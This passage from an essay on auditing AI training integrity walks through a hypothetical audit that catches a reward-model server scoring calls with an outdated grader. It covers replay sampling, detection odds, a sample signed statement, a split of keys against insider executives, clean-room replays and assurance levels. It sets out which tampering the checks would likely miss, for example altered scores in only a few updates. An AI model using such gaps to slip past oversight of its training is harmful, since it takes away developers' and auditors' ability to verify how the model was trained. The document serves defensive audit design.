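On the tenth day, 11 replayed calls to the reward model give scores that don't match the logged ones. The auditor reruns each call five times and gets the same new score every time, which rules out random noise. All 11 calls went to one of the developer's 40 reward-model servers during the 15 hours after it restarted. The auditor then tries older versions of the reward model, and last month's version reproduces the logged scores exactly.

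That server handled 3,750 calls in those 15 hours. The auditor replays them all, and last month's version of the grader reproduces every score. The declared version reproduces the scores for another 300 calls from the same server at other times and for 300 from the other servers.

The log entries still contain the declared version's hash because the server computed it when it first started and reused it after the restart without checking the new file. This bug could have been a careless mistake or a deliberate way to hide a substitution.

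The auditor therefore looks for evidence of intent. The code history shows whether the bug existed before anyone planned the run, and the server's records show whether a person or an automatic process restarted it. The auditor also checks whether the affected calls covered the usual mix of subjects and whether the older grader favoured any particular kind of answer. In this case, all the evidence points to an accident, although someone could have exploited a bug they already knew about.

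The router had spread the 3,750 affected answers over about 3,100 groups of 16, so up to 50,000 answers may have received the wrong advantage. The developer can go back to a state saved before the restart and repeat the training from there, or it can keep the model and disclose the fault. In this example it keeps the model and discloses the fault. The auditor was replaying calls once a day. Continuous replays would have had a 95% chance of catching the fault within four hours.

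An unexplained mismatch should weaken the auditor's conclusion. With one in the sample, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1,600 calls were substituted, instead of fewer than 1,000.

### What the final statement may say

The auditor could sign a statement like this one:

> We audited a training run of 2,500 updates and 10,000,000 grader calls, which produced the model whose weights have the hash given below. The developer declared three graders before the run. Every call has a signed receipt. After the developer had lodged the log, we replayed 30,112 randomly chosen calls, and all but eleven scores matched. Those eleven came from a server that loaded an earlier version of the reward model and used it for 3,750 calls. If something other than the declared graders had scored 1,000 or more of the remaining calls (0.01% of the run), we would have had about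 a 95% chance of finding at least one. We read 100 grader inputs and found only declared text. If 3% or more of the inputs had been faulty, we would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. We recomputed every advantage and reran 61 updates with the signed scores, and all the results matched. If the optimiser had used other scores in 125 or more updates (5%), we would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. We assume that replay exposes at least 99% of substitutions, as our trials indicated; that nobody could predict the draws; that no more than two of the five witnesses were dishonest; and that the training program numbered every call before routing it. We give no opinion on whether the graders reward good behaviour, whether anyone tampered with the training tasks, or whether the model is safe.

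The auditor may not shorten this to "the declared graders scored every episode", because that is false in this case and a sample could never establish it. The 0.01% is also an average over the whole run. If all 1,000 substituted calls had gone to the judge, they would make up 0.1% of its scores.

The statement is weakest on the optimiser. If someone had altered scores in only 20 updates, the reruns would have had about a 38% chance of finding one. Raising that to 95% would take rerunning about 350 updates, or 14% of the total. Reruns are also the least tested part of the audit.

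The hash of the weights ties the statement to one model. A company may have many versions of a model, including private ones for particular customers. If it trains the audited model any further, the weights change and the statement no longer applies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company's overall risk. They recommend that audit findings list the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when one fails.

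### Who holds the keys

An executive who is a possible insider must not be able to control the audit by giving orders. The duties could be divided like this:

| Duty | Who performs it | Protection against an executive |
|---|---|---|
| Signing receipts | Hardware in the grading servers | No employee can copy the key |
| Approving a new grader version | Any three of five keyholders: two from the developer, two from the auditor, one from a third organisation | The developer needs at least one outside signature |
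| Signing roots | Any four of five outside witnesses | The developer cannot replace an old root |
| Drawing the sample | A public beacon and a published program | Nobody chooses the calls |
| Running replays | The auditor's staff | The developer cannot see or change the results |
| Ruling on mismatches | A panel with one member each from the developer, the auditor and a third organisation | The developer can be outvoted |
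| Receiving the full report | An independent board committee and an outside oversight body | The company cannot bury the report |

The panel should decide only whether the evidence supports the developer's explanation. The company's engineers will usually understand a fault best, so the auditor needs their help, but they should not make the final judgment. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. If the panel cannot tell a fault from tampering, the auditor should report the cause as unknown. Identifying who was responsible for any tampering is a job for investigators with the power to question people and seize records.

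An auditor who depends on the developer for income may be reluctant to report a mismatch. For their higher levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

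A government agency could be the third organisation, but it would also need to be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Independence is especially important here because a government might itself benefit from a model with a secret loyalty. Witnesses in several countries, or a panel member whom no single government appoints, would reduce that risk.

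### Replaying secret material

To replay a call, the auditor needs the grader and the logged input, which may contain trade secrets or users' private data. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem. They let a "clean team" examine confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and keep that team out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest.

The audit could take place in a room where the machines have no outside connection. The stored inputs are small enough for the developer to move all of them into the room, so nobody at the company has to fetch the files the auditor selects, and the auditor can hide which domains receive extra checks. The software in the room reports only whether each score matched. Members of the clean team read an input only if its score didn't match or it is one of the 100 chosen for reading.

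For a very sensitive reward model, the best place for the room is probably a site that neither side controls, with the grader running inside a trusted execution environment. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested mutually protected evaluations in secure areas of NVIDIA H100 processors, but only on small systems not used in production.

The auditor's copy of the grader also needs checking. If the developer supplied it, the auditor hashes the files after they enter the room and compares the result with the declaration. The grader must then reproduce scores that the auditor recorded before the run. A second team should repeat about 300 replays on a machine it built itself. This would probably expose the original replay machine if it returns wrong scores at least 1% of the time.

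The auditor may also be careless or corrupt. An oversight body could test for this by secretly altering scores in a copy of the log and checking whether the auditor reports them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from rivals who undercut them. Both pieces come from people in the auditing business, who would gain from rules that favour established firms. Brundage and colleagues still recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would follow government-approved standards and could revoke accreditation.

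### Cost, delay and secrecy

Replay costs little. If each replay took 10 seconds on one processor, 30,000 would take about 83 hours and cost $250 at $3 an hour. Staff would cost far more. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a short audit with limited access costs $300,000–600,000, and that one with continuous access and specialised technical checks costs several million dollars a year.

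The burden on the developer depends on how it trains. Deterministic training can slow a run far more than deterministic grading does, so it may be reasonable to accept a tolerance for the updates but require exact matches for the scores. A developer could begin with the log and the replays and add the reruns later. The statement would then have to include the caveat that the auditor had not checked whether the optimiser used the scores.

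Companies racing to release models have reason to worry that an audit would delay them. Most replays can happen while training continues, leaving only the last day's calls, the extra draw and any unresolved mismatches for the end. A fixed deadline for investigations would keep a slow auditor from blocking a release indefinitely. If the deadline passes, the developer can release the model with any remaining mismatch listed as unexplained, and customers can decide how much that matters.

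Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is less of a problem for replay than for tests of a model's behaviour, because comparing two scores does not get harder as the model gets smarter. But more capable AI agents may be better at altering the training system, so the keys and logs will need stronger protection.

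Even in a clean room, auditors learn some secrets that a rival would value, such as how the developer writes its rubrics and which skills it trains. Contracts can ban auditors from working for competitors for a period, and each specialist can see only part of the material. The public needs only the statement, so the details can stay in the full report.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level adds to the access that the previous one requires:

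| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, some internal documents, written assurances about training | Any intentional concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Samples of training logs and data, compute records, interviews across the company | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
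| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Compromised monitoring, collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

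They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced general-purpose AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, an auditor largely accepts what the company says about its training. A company could therefore pass while using an undeclared grader, if the finished model behaved well in tests.

An AAL-2 auditor with samples of the training logs could already catch some accidents by reading 100 grader inputs and comparing the hashes on the grading servers with the declaration. But Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at this level assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-2 is therefore a poor match for an audit that treats executives as possible insider threats.

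The hypothetical audit uses evidence from the two highest levels to test one narrow claim. It is more practical than a full AAL-3 audit because the auditor doesn't have to examine every model and decision in the company. A specialist team could do it as part of a broader audit, and the lead auditor would be responsible for finding out whether other runs contributed to the released model.

### What companies have promised so far

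The main US commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general and that the commitments are voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the signatories announced no way to enforce the commitments.

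The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then they will also form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

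The reported wording does not cover training integrity. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the controls will monitor models' alignment and ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". Duball quotes similar language from the Accord. None of the quoted passages mentions graders, rewards or training records. An auditor hired to monitor model safety could ask for a grading log, but the quoted wording does not require a company to keep one.

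It also matters who receives the auditors' reports. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described several layers of oversight, from internal risk reviews to outside auditors whose reports the board would review independently. Zuckerberg also chairs that board. An independent committee could still review the reports properly, but if they stay with the board, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee did so.

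Rules that cover security in general do not necessarily require developers to keep evidence about graders. Brundage and colleagues judge that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover information security, but they compare broad categories of risk. A technical standard could be more specific. Banerjee and Aarne found that AI integrity had no equivalent of RAND's framework for protecting model weights from theft, which describes threats and recommends defences. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary security frameworks that cover a model's whole development. Such a framework could specify the fields of a grading log, the order of commitment and sampling, and the wording that an auditor may sign.
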